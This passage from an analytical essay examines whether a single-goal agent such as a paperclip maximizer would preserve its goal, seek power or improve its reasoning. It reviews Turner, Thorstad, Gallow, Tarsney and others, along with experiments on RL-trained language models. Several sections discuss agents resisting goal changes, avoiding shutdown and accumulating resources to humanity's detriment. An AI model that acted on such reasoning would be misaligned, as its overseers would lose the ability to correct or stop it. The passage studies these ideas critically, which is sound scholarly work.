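The critic seems to be right. Suppose that Marian instead leaves the lid off the paint, knowing that it will dry out overnight. Everyone would call that irrational on the first day, because she expects the wall to stay half painted. The wall stays half painted in both cases, so to treat them differently, one must think that Marian cares about avoiding failure at whatever she wants at the time, when by hypothesis she wants a blue wall.

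### Which goal scores tomorrow

Some of the disagreement comes from leaving open how an agent scores its future. Commenters on the paper write out two possibilities:

score by the present goal = sum over all future times of (how good the state at that time is by the goal the agent has now)

score by the goal of the moment = sum over all future times of (how good the state at that time is by the goal the agent will have then)

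Suppose an agent will make ten paperclips today. It can keep its goal and make ten more tomorrow, or it can change its goal tonight and spend tomorrow baking ten cakes or counting specks of dust, of which there are a million within reach.

| Plan | Score by the present goal | Score by the goal of the moment |
|---|---|---|
| Keep wanting paperclips | 20 | 20 |
| Switch to cakes | 10 | 20 |
| Switch to counting dust | 10 | 1,000,010 |

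An agent that uses the first formula keeps its goal, while one that uses the second doesn't mind switching to cakes and would much rather switch to dust. A commenter cites earlier work in which Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter concluded that agents resist a change of goal if they evaluate the future with their current goal.

Southan replies in the discussion that the paper assumes neither formula. It claims only that an agent would not be irrational for dropping its goal, and does not predict that agents will do so. He grants that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that an AI might preserve its goals for reasons unrelated to instrumental convergence, such as having preferences like Gandhi's.

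A paperclip maximizer has such preferences by definition. It counts paperclips over the lifetime of the universe, including those that would exist after it had stopped wanting them, so it uses the first formula and has reason to keep its goal. The timing problem matters more for claims about all rational agents. An agent might pursue something for its own sake without caring whether it will still want that thing later. Such an agent could lose interest in paperclips without any defect in its reasoning, so its intelligence alone is not enough to infer that it will resist a change to its goal.

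### When changing a goal serves it

Even an agent that judges every option by its present goal will sometimes change that goal on purpose, when it expects the change to serve the original goal better. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe cases in which this happens because other agents respond to what an agent wants. This usually requires the agent to care how others treat it and the others to see at least part of its utility function.

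One of their cases, with numbers added here, is a promise that nobody would believe. A paperclip maximizer wants to borrow Alice's mill, which would let it make 1,000 paperclips instead of 500. It offers to pay her afterwards with steel that would otherwise make 200 paperclips.

1. Once the maximizer has used the mill, paying Alice would leave it with 800 paperclips and breaking its promise would leave it with 1,000. It would break the promise.
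2. Alice foresees this and keeps her mill, so the maximizer makes 500.
3. Before asking her, the maximizer could rewrite its utility function to subtract 300 points for a broken promise, and let her inspect the code.
4. Breaking the promise would then score 1,000 − 300 = 700, and keeping it would score 800. Alice can see that it will pay, so she lends the mill, and it ends up with 800 paperclips.

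The maximizer rewrites itself because 800 is better than 500 by the standard of its original goal. It now wants two things for their own sake. It added the second because doing so served the first, which was its only goal at the time.

A good reputation could sometimes serve the same purpose. But Miller and colleagues note that an agent able to rewrite itself has less to lose from a bad reputation, because it can cheat now and make itself trustworthy later. It would gain even more if it could convince Alice that it had changed when it hadn't, so she should look for evidence that is hard to fake. Honesty also isn't always useful. In a negotiation over $100, an agent that would hate to accept less than $80 will probably get $80, but if the other agent has the same preference, both get nothing.

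One strange example is a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies. It publicly changes itself to hate green paperclips so that enemies who want to hurt it will make them. Its original goal counts green paperclips the same as any others, so the enemies would be advancing that goal.

Häggström adds a case in which a more powerful AI captures the maximizer and orders it to start caring about ecosystems. If the maximizer obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, but if it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. The maximizer gives up its goal because doing so results in more paperclips. Häggström notes that the threat seems not to work on agents that follow functional decision theory, a controversial approach designed partly to make an agent immune to blackmail.

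A series of such changes can end badly. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance, and each changes its goal to value both products equally. They then meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its tastes. They agree because, by their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks that peace will allow outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximizer now hates paperclips, although it approved of each change when it made it. Miller and colleagues conclude that it should have accepted the first change only if it also made itself refuse any later change that was worse by its original goal.

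Miller and colleagues present these cases as exceptions to orthogonality, because how an agent changes its goal will depend on how intelligent it is. They accept that an agent far more powerful than everything around it would have no such reason to change, but suggest that agents competing on the edge of survival might give up nearly everything they first wanted in order to be attractive allies and dangerous enemies. These agents change because of what others will do, not because they discover that paperclips are pointless, and when the change goes well it shows that they reason well about their original goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) likewise treats such cases as exceptions to a general tendency to preserve goals.

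### Trusting a successor

An agent that chooses to keep its goal may still lose it when it upgrades itself or builds a smarter successor. The paperclip maximizer would want to be sure that its successor also aimed to maximize paperclips, and that the successor's successor did too. Researchers use the term "tiling agent" for an agent that can approve an endless series of agents like itself, because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

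A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes it hard to prove that the series is safe. Suppose the maximizer takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe for paperclip production. It considers switching on a successor that follows the same rule, also using T. The successor is cleverer, so the maximizer can't check its future actions one by one. It knows only that the successor will have proved each of them safe in T. To approve the successor, the maximizer therefore has to prove in T that whatever T proves safe really is safe.

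Löb's theorem rules this out. If T proves "if T proves a statement, then the statement is true" for a particular statement, then T proves the statement itself. Take the statement F, "melting down every factory is safe", and suppose T proves "if T proves F, then F". The proof runs as follows:

1. Logicians can construct a sentence S that T proves to be equivalent to "if T proves S, then F".
2. If T proved S, it would also prove that it did, since checking a proof is mechanical. It would then prove F. T can reproduce this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves F".
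3. Combining this with the supposition, T proves "if T proves S, then F".
4. That is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
5. T can verify this proof, so it proves "T proves S". With step 3, that gives F.

A system that could prove that all its own proofs are reliable would therefore prove both that melting down the factories is safe and that it is not. The maximizer could approve a successor that used a weaker system, because a stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is reliable. But if the maximizer started 100 steps above the weakest system it was willing to use, this would allow at most 100 generations of successors, each able to prove less than the one before.

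The proof works for any F, including the goal of human happiness or a set of fifty different goals. The same theorem would apply to the paid agent if it insisted on proving that its cleverer assistants would keep earning its pay. The difficulty therefore doesn't count against a single or trivial goal. People trust their colleagues without such proofs, and an agent could settle for strong evidence. Everitt and colleagues note that logical induction, the betting market over mathematical statements that Taylor used in her argument, avoids this kind of obstacle when agents reason about improved versions of themselves.

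Simple formulas such as AIXI describe agents that cannot modify themselves, so a critic of orthogonality could object that an agent able to rewrite its own code would abandon its goal. Yudkowsky answers this objection, though only for idealized agents, by citing later work on agents that can reason about themselves. These agents keep their preferences whatever utility function they start with.

### Which goals would last

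Still, perhaps only some goals survive reflection in agents that could really exist. Yudkowsky attributes a suggestion like this to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, though he says he may be misquoting him. Christiano doesn't think it's the most likely possibility, but gives it some weight. A powerful agent with limited computing power may have to keep retraining parts of itself, and it can supervise the retraining properly only if it can check the results against its goal. It can do this directly if the goal concerns its own sense data, such as the number of paperclips its camera shows, but not if the goal concerns how many paperclips exist, including those behind walls or in distant factories.

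Häggström, crediting Armstrong, describes such possibilities as paths through the space of goals. An agent moves along a path as it revises its goal, and it may eventually reach a goal it no longer changes. If orthogonality is right, almost any goal can be such an endpoint. If the whole Moral Realism Tall Order is right, every path leads to the one true morality. There may also be an intermediate number of endpoints, in which case designers would have to find them and give an AI an initial goal close enough to a good one to lead there.

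Christiano's suggestion is an example of the intermediate case, and it would be a problem for both paperclip maximizers and moral realists. An agent that wanted real paperclips might come to want pictures of them, and one that wanted people to flourish might come to want reports that they were flourishing. If the paid agent cared only about a payment signal it could observe directly, it would keep its motive while the maximizer lost its own, and the maximizer would then have a real disadvantage in self-reflection. But a paid agent that wanted real music and real company would have the same disadvantage, because it would come from wanting something in the outside world.

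## Whether different goals lead to the same intermediate goals

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same things, including goal preservation, knowledge and the ability to plan. The argument that a single goal causes no defect relies mainly on the last two. Several philosophers have recently argued that the thesis supports much less than its defenders think, though most of these philosophers' arguments are about power and resources.

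### Bostrom's thesis and its five candidates

Bostrom's thesis is that achieving certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those instrumental goals. This wording allows exceptions, so one agent that wants to die or one situation in which money is useless would not refute the thesis. Bostrom adds that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize what would serve their goals, which should make the thesis a better guide to their behavior.

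He proposes five instrumental goals of this kind:

- Self-preservation.
- Goal preservation, which he calls goal-content integrity.
- Cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning and more information usually lead to better decisions.
- Technological perfection, because better technology gets more of what the agent wants from the same inputs.
- Resource acquisition, because mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose.

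He also gives limits for most of these intermediate goals. A program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive. A technology that helps one agent achieve its goals can hinder another. For example, the handloom weavers who opposed mechanized looms may have had good reason to, since the looms made their skills worthless. An agent that can't turn raw materials into anything useful may have no reason to collect them. If an agent starts late, its competitors may have already taken everything.

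Bostrom credits the idea to two 2008 papers by Omohundro, who called these tendencies "basic AI drives", meaning that an advanced AI will have them unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and sometimes resists. Most people have good instrumental reasons to fill in their tax returns, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

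### Useful, pursued and pursued to an extreme

It is not obvious that agents will pursue whatever would be useful to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims:

- Usefulness: certain means would raise the chances of achieving many different goals.
- Pursuit: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means.
- Extreme pursuit: many are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

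Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So an agent can choose not to pursue something that would help it achieve its goals. An agent that does pursue something useful need not go to extremes to get it, since nearly everyone wants a salary but hardly anyone tries to take over the world.

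Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. Some people have suggested to him that a superintelligence could acquire wealth and technology with much smaller downsides. He replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this suggestion already assumes something about what the superintelligence wants.

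A paperclip maximizer doesn't care about fairness, so Thorstad's reason for leaving the bank alone doesn't apply to it. It would leave the bank alone only if robbery was likely to reduce production, perhaps because the police would seize its factory. Gallow's point does apply, but the agent measures every loss in paperclips, so it can compare losses directly with the expected gain. It is easier to infer that an agent will pursue a useful means if it has a single final goal, because it has no other final goals to weigh against that means.

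Thorstad finds that many authors define instrumental convergence as a claim about what is useful to agents, then assume or argue that agents will pursue it. A common argument for the further claim that they will pursue it to extremes relies on misalignment, which roughly means that an AI has goals people would not want it to have. According to this argument, people will soon deploy many misaligned AIs, which would seek enough power to disempower humanity. But an AI that slightly overvalued people's drinking green tea would also be misaligned, and nobody expects it to seize the world. The argument requires an AI that hardly minds disempowering people, or one that values something else enough to outweigh the harm.

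Thorstad doubts that training will produce such AIs. He asked GPT-4o, which he considers far from the best language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Its answer was that it would not infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. This is weak evidence, because a model may behave worse than its answers suggest. His doubts are also only about which AIs people will build. They give no reason to think that a paperclip maximizer, which is badly misaligned by definition, would be restrained if it existed.

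### Counting the goals that favour more options

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give convergence a mathematical basis in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), which Thorstad explains and criticizes. In a small example of their argument, an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to end state A. The right door leads to a room from which the agent can go on to end state B, C or D. The agent can't leave an end state once it reaches it. If each end state is equally likely to suit the agent's goal best, the right door is optimal for three goals in four.

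Turner and colleagues start from any goal and count the ways of reassigning its scores among the states, so they don't have to assume that all goals are equally likely. If a goal scores the four end states 3, 2, 1 and 0, those scores can be assigned in 24 ways. Six of them give A the highest score, which makes the left door best, and the other 18 make the right door best. Any four different scores give the same proportions.

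They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In this example, their definition reduces to:

power behind a door = average, over possible goals, of the highest score the agent can reach through that door

If every score is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the power behind the left door is 0.5 and the power behind the right door is 0.75, the average value of the largest of three such numbers. Turner and colleagues prove that if one position offers a copy of everything a second position offers, and perhaps more, then at least as many reassignments of the scores give the first position more power than the second as give it less.

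Turner and colleagues apply their result mainly to shutdown. Models of this kind often represent being off as a single state, like A, that the agent can never leave. An agent that stays on can still reach many other states, so for most reassignments the best policy avoids shutdown. They also conjecture that if an agent cares about the future almost as much as the present, its best policy will tend to involve accumulating resources to the detriment of other agents.

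The three-in-four result depends on treating every reassignment as equally likely. If engineers trained an agent so that A would suit its goal best nine times in ten, the right door would be optimal only one time in ten, even though the 24 reassignments would be the same. Thorstad gives the example of meeting an old lady who needs to cross the street. He would like to help her and would hate to rob her. Swapping those two scores describes someone who would rather rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more reassignments that favor a crime. But those extra reassignments don't make it any more likely that he would have wanted to commit one.

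The result also depends on how the model divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If the left door led to ten dreams instead of A, and each of the 13 end states was equally likely to be best, the left door would be optimal for ten goals in thirteen. If agents would prefer Dreamland, people could remove the danger by telling AIs about it. If a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are much alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents prefer, and the argument that they will avoid shutdown has the same weakness.

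A defender could reply that the goals people worry about mostly concern the outside world. An agent with such a goal would value all the dreams about equally but care a great deal about which outside state it reached. That seems true of the goal of making paperclips. However, this reply relies on an assumption about what agents want, which counting was meant to avoid.

Thorstad also objects that power in this sense only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could seek it to save the whales. Counting reassignments adds nothing when the goal is known. If A contains a billion paperclips and B, C and D contain none, a paperclip maximizer will take the left door even though it gives up all its other options.

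### An agent with random desires

Gallow starts by assuming we know nothing about what an agent wants. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns a random score to every complete way the world could turn out, representing how much she likes it. The scores all have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. They are independent, so knowing how much Sia likes some worlds doesn't help predict how much she likes the others. Gallow then asks whether she is more likely to make some choices than others.

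In a single decision between two acts, she is as likely to prefer studying to doing nothing as the reverse. When there are more acts, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance, if the scores all follow the same bell curve. Suppose one act leads to a certain world for sure, and two others each lead to one of four further worlds, all equally likely. Averaging over four worlds evens out high and low scores, so the certain act is more likely to have an extreme expected score, good or bad. It is the best of the three about 40% of the time, and each of the others is best about 30% of the time.

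Gallow finds two more biases when Sia makes a series of decisions. In many cases she will tend to preserve her desires, and she will also tend to make choices that leave her more options later. If she can take a prize today or wait for one of four different prizes on the following days, there is a four in five chance that her favourite is one of the later prizes and she will wait.

This bias is much like the one in Turner's doors, but it is not a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. All else equal, the bias makes her more likely to play, because nearly all her available plans begin with a round of roulette.

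Gallow therefore concedes that the convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth", and thinks goal preservation is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But he finds no general bias towards survival, technology, resources or cognitive enhancement. He suggests that enhancement could leave more to chance, since Sia would not know what she would choose once cleverer.

That would be a serious problem for the no-defect argument if a paperclip maximizer's desires were like Sia's, but they are not. Sia's scores for different worlds are independent, so her love of a world with a million paperclips is no evidence that she would like one with a million and one. Nor is it evidence that she would like the same million if she had studied chemistry for an hour to make them, since she might dislike worlds in which she studied.

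Gallow deliberately includes preferences about how outcomes come about. For example, an agent that most wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to seize resources. A paperclip maximizer also takes into account the time it loses by studying, but it values any two worlds with the same number of paperclips equally, however they came about. Gallow's results show how little we can predict about an agent when we know nothing about its goal, but we know the paperclip maximizer's goal exactly.

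### Power that serves every goal

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offers a partial reply to the critics, including one result that does not depend on how likely different goals are. Tarsney describes an agent's position by the probabilities the agent can give to the possible final outcomes. In one of his definitions, a position confers more power than another if the agent can do everything it could in the other and also shift the probabilities a little further in every direction.

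Suppose that a machine will make a paperclip, a staple or a pin, each with a probability of one-third, and the agent cannot influence which. A free upgrade would let the agent shift up to five percentage points of probability from any product to any other. An agent that wants a paperclip could raise its chance from about 33% to about 38%. An agent that wants a staple could do the same for staples, and an agent that hates pins could make a pin less likely. Every expected-utility maximizer that prefers one of the three products to another would take the upgrade, and would accept at least some small sacrifice or risk to get it.

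This is the clearest sense in which one means can serve almost any goal, and showing this doesn't require counting goals or guessing which are common. Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing power can give an agent this kind of power, though he grants that the claim involves quite a bit of idealization. Survival usually qualifies too, if a living agent could always produce the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information qualifies in a weaker sense because, as in Good's theorem, an agent can always ignore what it learns.

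Tarsney and Gallow appear to disagree about knowledge because they describe different agents. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, and he leaves aside agents that also have preferences about their own actions. Gallow's agent may care how an outcome came about, including whether reaching it required study. A paperclip maximizer, like Tarsney's agents, cares only about final outcomes.

Tarsney also describes the limits of his result. Real choices rarely meet his condition, because almost every action rules something out. In many other cases, we have to know something about an agent's goal to tell which option gives it more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto would let the agent rule out one and leave the other three equally likely. A boost would let it raise one outcome's probability to one-half and leave one-sixth for each of the others. An agent that is easy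 to please gives three of the outcomes a value of 1 and the fourth a value of 0, while an agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a value of 1 and the rest 0.

| Agent | Expected score with the veto | Expected score with the boost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 | Veto |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 | Boost |

An agent with a single goal might want only to avoid a fire, or only to own a particular stamp. Tarsney uses cases like these to prove that no measure of power can rank every pair of options so that an agent with unknown goals is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one.

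He thinks that convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power would serve almost any goal, so most agents would want it unless they were already doing very well or would have to sacrifice a lot to pursue it. Convergence may predict little in a world of many similarly powerful agents, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out other things the agent might want, such as a quiet private life.

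An agent can sometimes gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could have decided the toppings. But he thinks agents who want different things and won't defer to each other probably have to compete for at least some of their power.

### A reason to do one thing rather than another

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what makes something an instrumental reason. Most philosophers accept that an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals. A natural view is that an action promotes a goal by making it more likely to be achieved, but this view doesn't specify the baseline for comparison.

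One answer is "more likely than if the agent did nothing". Suppose, however, that a job applicant is certain to get the job as long as he does nothing, and certain to lose it if he does anything at all. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin finds similar counterexamples to other baselines and concludes that promotion always involves a comparison between two actions:

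doing X rather than Y promotes a goal if (probability of achieving it given X) > (probability of achieving it given Y)

Instrumental reasons then involve the same comparison. Sharadin's example is a man called Brett. Whatever Brett wants, he almost certainly has an instrumental reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. This gives nobody reason to fear him unless he is likely to face that choice.

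Sharadin makes the same objection to the claim that nearly any superintelligent agent has reason to acquire extreme levels of resources. He accepts that acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal. But an agent will rarely face that choice, and people could make it even rarer by guaranteeing every agent a basic income. A more worrying claim would be that acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources promotes almost any goal, but Sharadin denies that it does. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now at the corner store is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

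Bostrom argues that even an agent that wanted to make just 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources forever, because it could use them to check repeatedly that it had made 32. Each check would add less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as it lost nothing by checking and had nothing better to do. The person buying gum has no time for such precautions. So a modest goal can still lead an agent to seek unlimited resources, but only if it has time to use them and loses nothing by doing so.

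Sharadin's objection is therefore effective against claims about nearly all goals, but it has little force against claims about the paperclip maximizer. No number of paperclips satisfies this agent, so acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources usually promotes its goal. The objection also applies to knowledge. Knowing a fair amount rather than nothing helps with nearly every goal, but knowing everything about chemistry rather than a fair amount helps with only some.

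### What the no-defect argument requires

The no-defect argument requires only that a single-goal agent have reason to learn and plan to the extent that this helps it achieve its goal, not that agents with different goals converge on seeking power. Even if Thorstad is right that few agents would ever try to disempower humanity, a paperclip maximizer might still reason as well as an agent paid to make paperclips.

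Yudkowsky's argument that a paperclip maximizer would study physics doesn't depend on other goals, and would hold even if an agent that collects stamps had no use for physics. Convergence matters for the broader claim that agents with all sorts of single goals would become knowledgeable and good at planning. Without convergence, the paperclip maximizer could be an exception, and most single-goal agents could be competent at their own tasks and little else.

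The broader claim has some support. Sharadin describes epistemic instrumentalists, philosophers who hold that people have reason to believe what the evidence supports because doing so is useful for almost any goal. He notes that the view is controversial. It is also modest, since an agent can believe what its evidence supports without looking for more.

Bostrom gives several reasons why an agent might not seek to improve its mind. For example, someone who never bets may lose very little by having inconsistent probabilities, and could waste a lot of effort trying to correct them. Inconsistency is more harmful to someone who does bet, because a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. An agent with reliable expert advice may also need little knowledge of its own, as in Armstrong's example of an ordinary AI that asks an oracle which plan will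 make the most paperclips. But Bostrom thinks an agent with a fairly unbounded goal and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would value cognitive enhancement very highly.

The case for seeking knowledge also overlaps with the case for seeking resources, because thinking takes computers and energy. An agent that always benefited from more thinking would always have a use for more of both. But many useful kinds of knowledge require very little of either, so an agent could learn a great deal without extreme resources.

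General intelligence is possible because many tasks draw on the same abilities, so its existence is further evidence that different goals share useful means. Arithmetic, a good memory, an understanding of other people and the habit of breaking a large task into parts all help with making paperclips, baking bread and building a bridge. If every goal required entirely different knowledge and methods, a mind could collect separate skills, each as narrow as Deep Blue's, but no ability would make it better at achieving goals in general.

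This argument supports the claim about usefulness, but whether an agent has reason to acquire the abilities still depends on its goal. Algebra helps with a huge number of goals, but nobody needs to learn it to buy a stick of gum. A hard final goal, though, can provide varied practice. For example, what a paperclip maximizer learns about people by hiring them will help it bargain with suppliers. So even if, as a critic could say, people developed their general abilities by pursuing many different goals, and the overlap only explains why practice at one carries over to another, an agent with one hard goal might develop such abilities too.

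### Three goals that call for different amounts of thought

How much thinking an agent has reason to do varies greatly with its goal, even among agents with a single goal. Suppose it is 11 a.m. and an agent has a machine that takes ten minutes to try to make a paperclip and succeeds 90% of the time. The agent could first study the machine for 40 minutes, which would raise the success rate to 99%.

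If the agent wants one paperclip by noon, it has time for six attempts. The chance that all six fail is 0.1^6, or one in a million. If it studies first, it has time for only two attempts, and the chance that both fail is 0.01^2, or one in ten thousand, so it should start without studying.

If the agent's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible forever, studying first takes the time of four attempts, which would have produced 3.6 paperclips on average. Each later attempt yields 0.09 more paperclips on average than it would have without studying, so the agent makes up the loss within 40 attempts, which take less than seven hours.

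| Goal | Start at once | Study first |
|---|---|---|
| One paperclip by noon | 99.9999% chance of success | 99.99% chance of success |
| As many as possible (total after time for 10,000 attempts) | 9,000 paperclips | About 9,896 paperclips |

The agent with a deadline will know less about the machine, but it has no cognitive defect. An agent paid for one paperclip by noon should make the same choice. Gallow gives a similar example in which Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to improve her mind first would be irrational because it would only delay the delivery.

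The two paperclip goals can be equally simple to state and involve the same product, so a goal's narrowness doesn't determine how much thought it calls for. That depends more on how long the agent can keep improving its results and how much difference better thinking makes.

A third agent wants to know as little as possible. Bostrom allows for goals that involve ignorance, and this goal gives the agent reason to avoid information and cognitive enhancement. The agent may even have reason to switch itself off, which would also make it an exception to self-preservation.

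Bostrom mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent that wanted to know as little as possible in the long run might similarly have to think for a while first, to learn how to erase its memory and prevent anyone from restoring it. Once ignorant, it would have succeeded by its own standard. An agent that sought ignorance only for payment would be no better at achieving it, and might end up knowing slightly more if it had to remember to collect the money.

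## What trained AI systems show

Researchers can experiment on trained AI systems, unlike the hypothetical paperclip maximizer, but they can't set a trained system's goal by definition, as the thought experiment does for the maximizer. Developers choose only the training objective, which is the score that training pushes the system to raise. Training a system on one objective does not give it one final goal, so these experiments are indirect evidence about single-goal agents.

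### A training objective is not a final goal

Suppose engineers train a language model on maths problems and reward it with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the network so that rewarded answers become more likely. The algorithm uses the score, but the model may never represent it. The trained model's goal might be to give correct answers or to get high scores, or it might have a collection of good habits and no final goal. All three kinds of model would do equally well in training, and would behave differently only in situations such as one where a wrong answer earned a high score.

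Language models are also far from a pure case of an agent with a single fixed goal. They first learn to predict human writing, then usually go through several more training stages, each with its own objective. AlphaZero is a purer case because it learned only from the results of games, but it only plays board games.

The experiments can still test some claims made earlier about minds in general. One is that training a system hard on a single objective narrows what it can do. Another is that engineers can change what a system aims at without changing the rest of it.

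### One attempt and many attempts

The best evidence on narrowing comes from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding. Researchers compare the trained model with the base model, the same model before this training. They give each one k attempts at every problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

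chance of solving the problem in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on any one attempt. It solves one problem on average with one attempt at each, but almost certainly solves all ten with 256 attempts at each. Training then raises its chance to 90% on nine of the problems and lowers it to zero on the tenth. The trained model solves 8.1 problems on average with one attempt at each, but can't solve more than nine however many attempts it gets.

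*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in maths, coding and visual reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 2,000 hard maths problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
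| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

With a larger model and a different set of problems, the base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. There are small exceptions. With one training algorithm, the trained model scored 69.7% on the 821 problems, slightly above the base model, and on an easier test the score within 256 attempts rose from 96.2% to 97.2% before falling.

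The gains seem to come mostly from problems the base model could already solve. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses could inflate such counts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in an easier set. Each model had solved 25 of these. The base model gave sound reasoning in at least one attempt on 24 of its 25, and the trained model did so on 23.

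### Why hard problems teach the model nothing

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain part of the mechanism. A common training method has the model attempt each problem several times and scores every attempt against the others:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

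If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and become more likely, while the wrong ones get about −0.6 and become less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on training. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight will include a success less than 1% of the time. Training therefore keeps strengthening whatever already works, and new kinds of success seldom appear.

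Programs that learned Go or Atari games from scratch discovered new strategies. But Yue and colleagues point out that a language model has vastly more possible outputs to explore, and that it starts with patterns learned from human text. Those patterns help it find some correct answers, but outputs that depart from them are mostly nonsense and receive no reward.

### Longer training and other replies

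One reply is that the training was too short and too narrow. Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced ProRL, which uses more training steps and a wider range of tasks, and reported that it extended what a model could solve. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested two ProRL models, allowing thousands of attempts on many problems. Out of about 3,400 questions, the later version solved 48 that its base model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that its base model had solved. With few attempts, it did much better than its base model on some tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL training raised success with one attempt from 12% to 96%, although both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, the trained model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts shown.

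*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides better evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities. Its base model solved none of the problems in one synthetic family, with 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after training in stages. A base model that fails 128 times may still have a tiny chance of success, so the training might have made very rare successes common rather than created a new ability, though the difference would hardly matter to anyone using the model.

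Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that training produces real gains that the totals don't show. They found that some problems a base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. They attribute the losses to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. Once the model succeeds on a problem in one attempt out of eight, it is virtually certain to succeed within 256, so more practice on that problem can't widen the range of problems it can solve but can still make its answers more alike. On two benchmarks, going from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the training problems raised success with one attempt from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut success within 256 attempts from 75.2% to 70.6%.

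Chen and colleagues' remedy gives most of the weight to problems that the model has just failed eight times. The model can learn from these because the remedy penalizes wrong answers directly instead of comparing them with the group's average. On 500 maths problems, a model trained this way solved 75.6% with one attempt and 96.6% within 256, while the base model solved 64.5% and 96.2%. The common method solved slightly more with one attempt (77.5%) but fewer within 256 (93.0%). They tested the remedy only on models of about seven billion parameters and with one set of training problems.

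Cai and colleagues add help from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, it supplies worked solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of the trained model's ability, and reinforcement learning follows. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. A few worked solutions seem to be enough for a model to solve problems it would miss by trial and error, but the model did not find those solutions itself.

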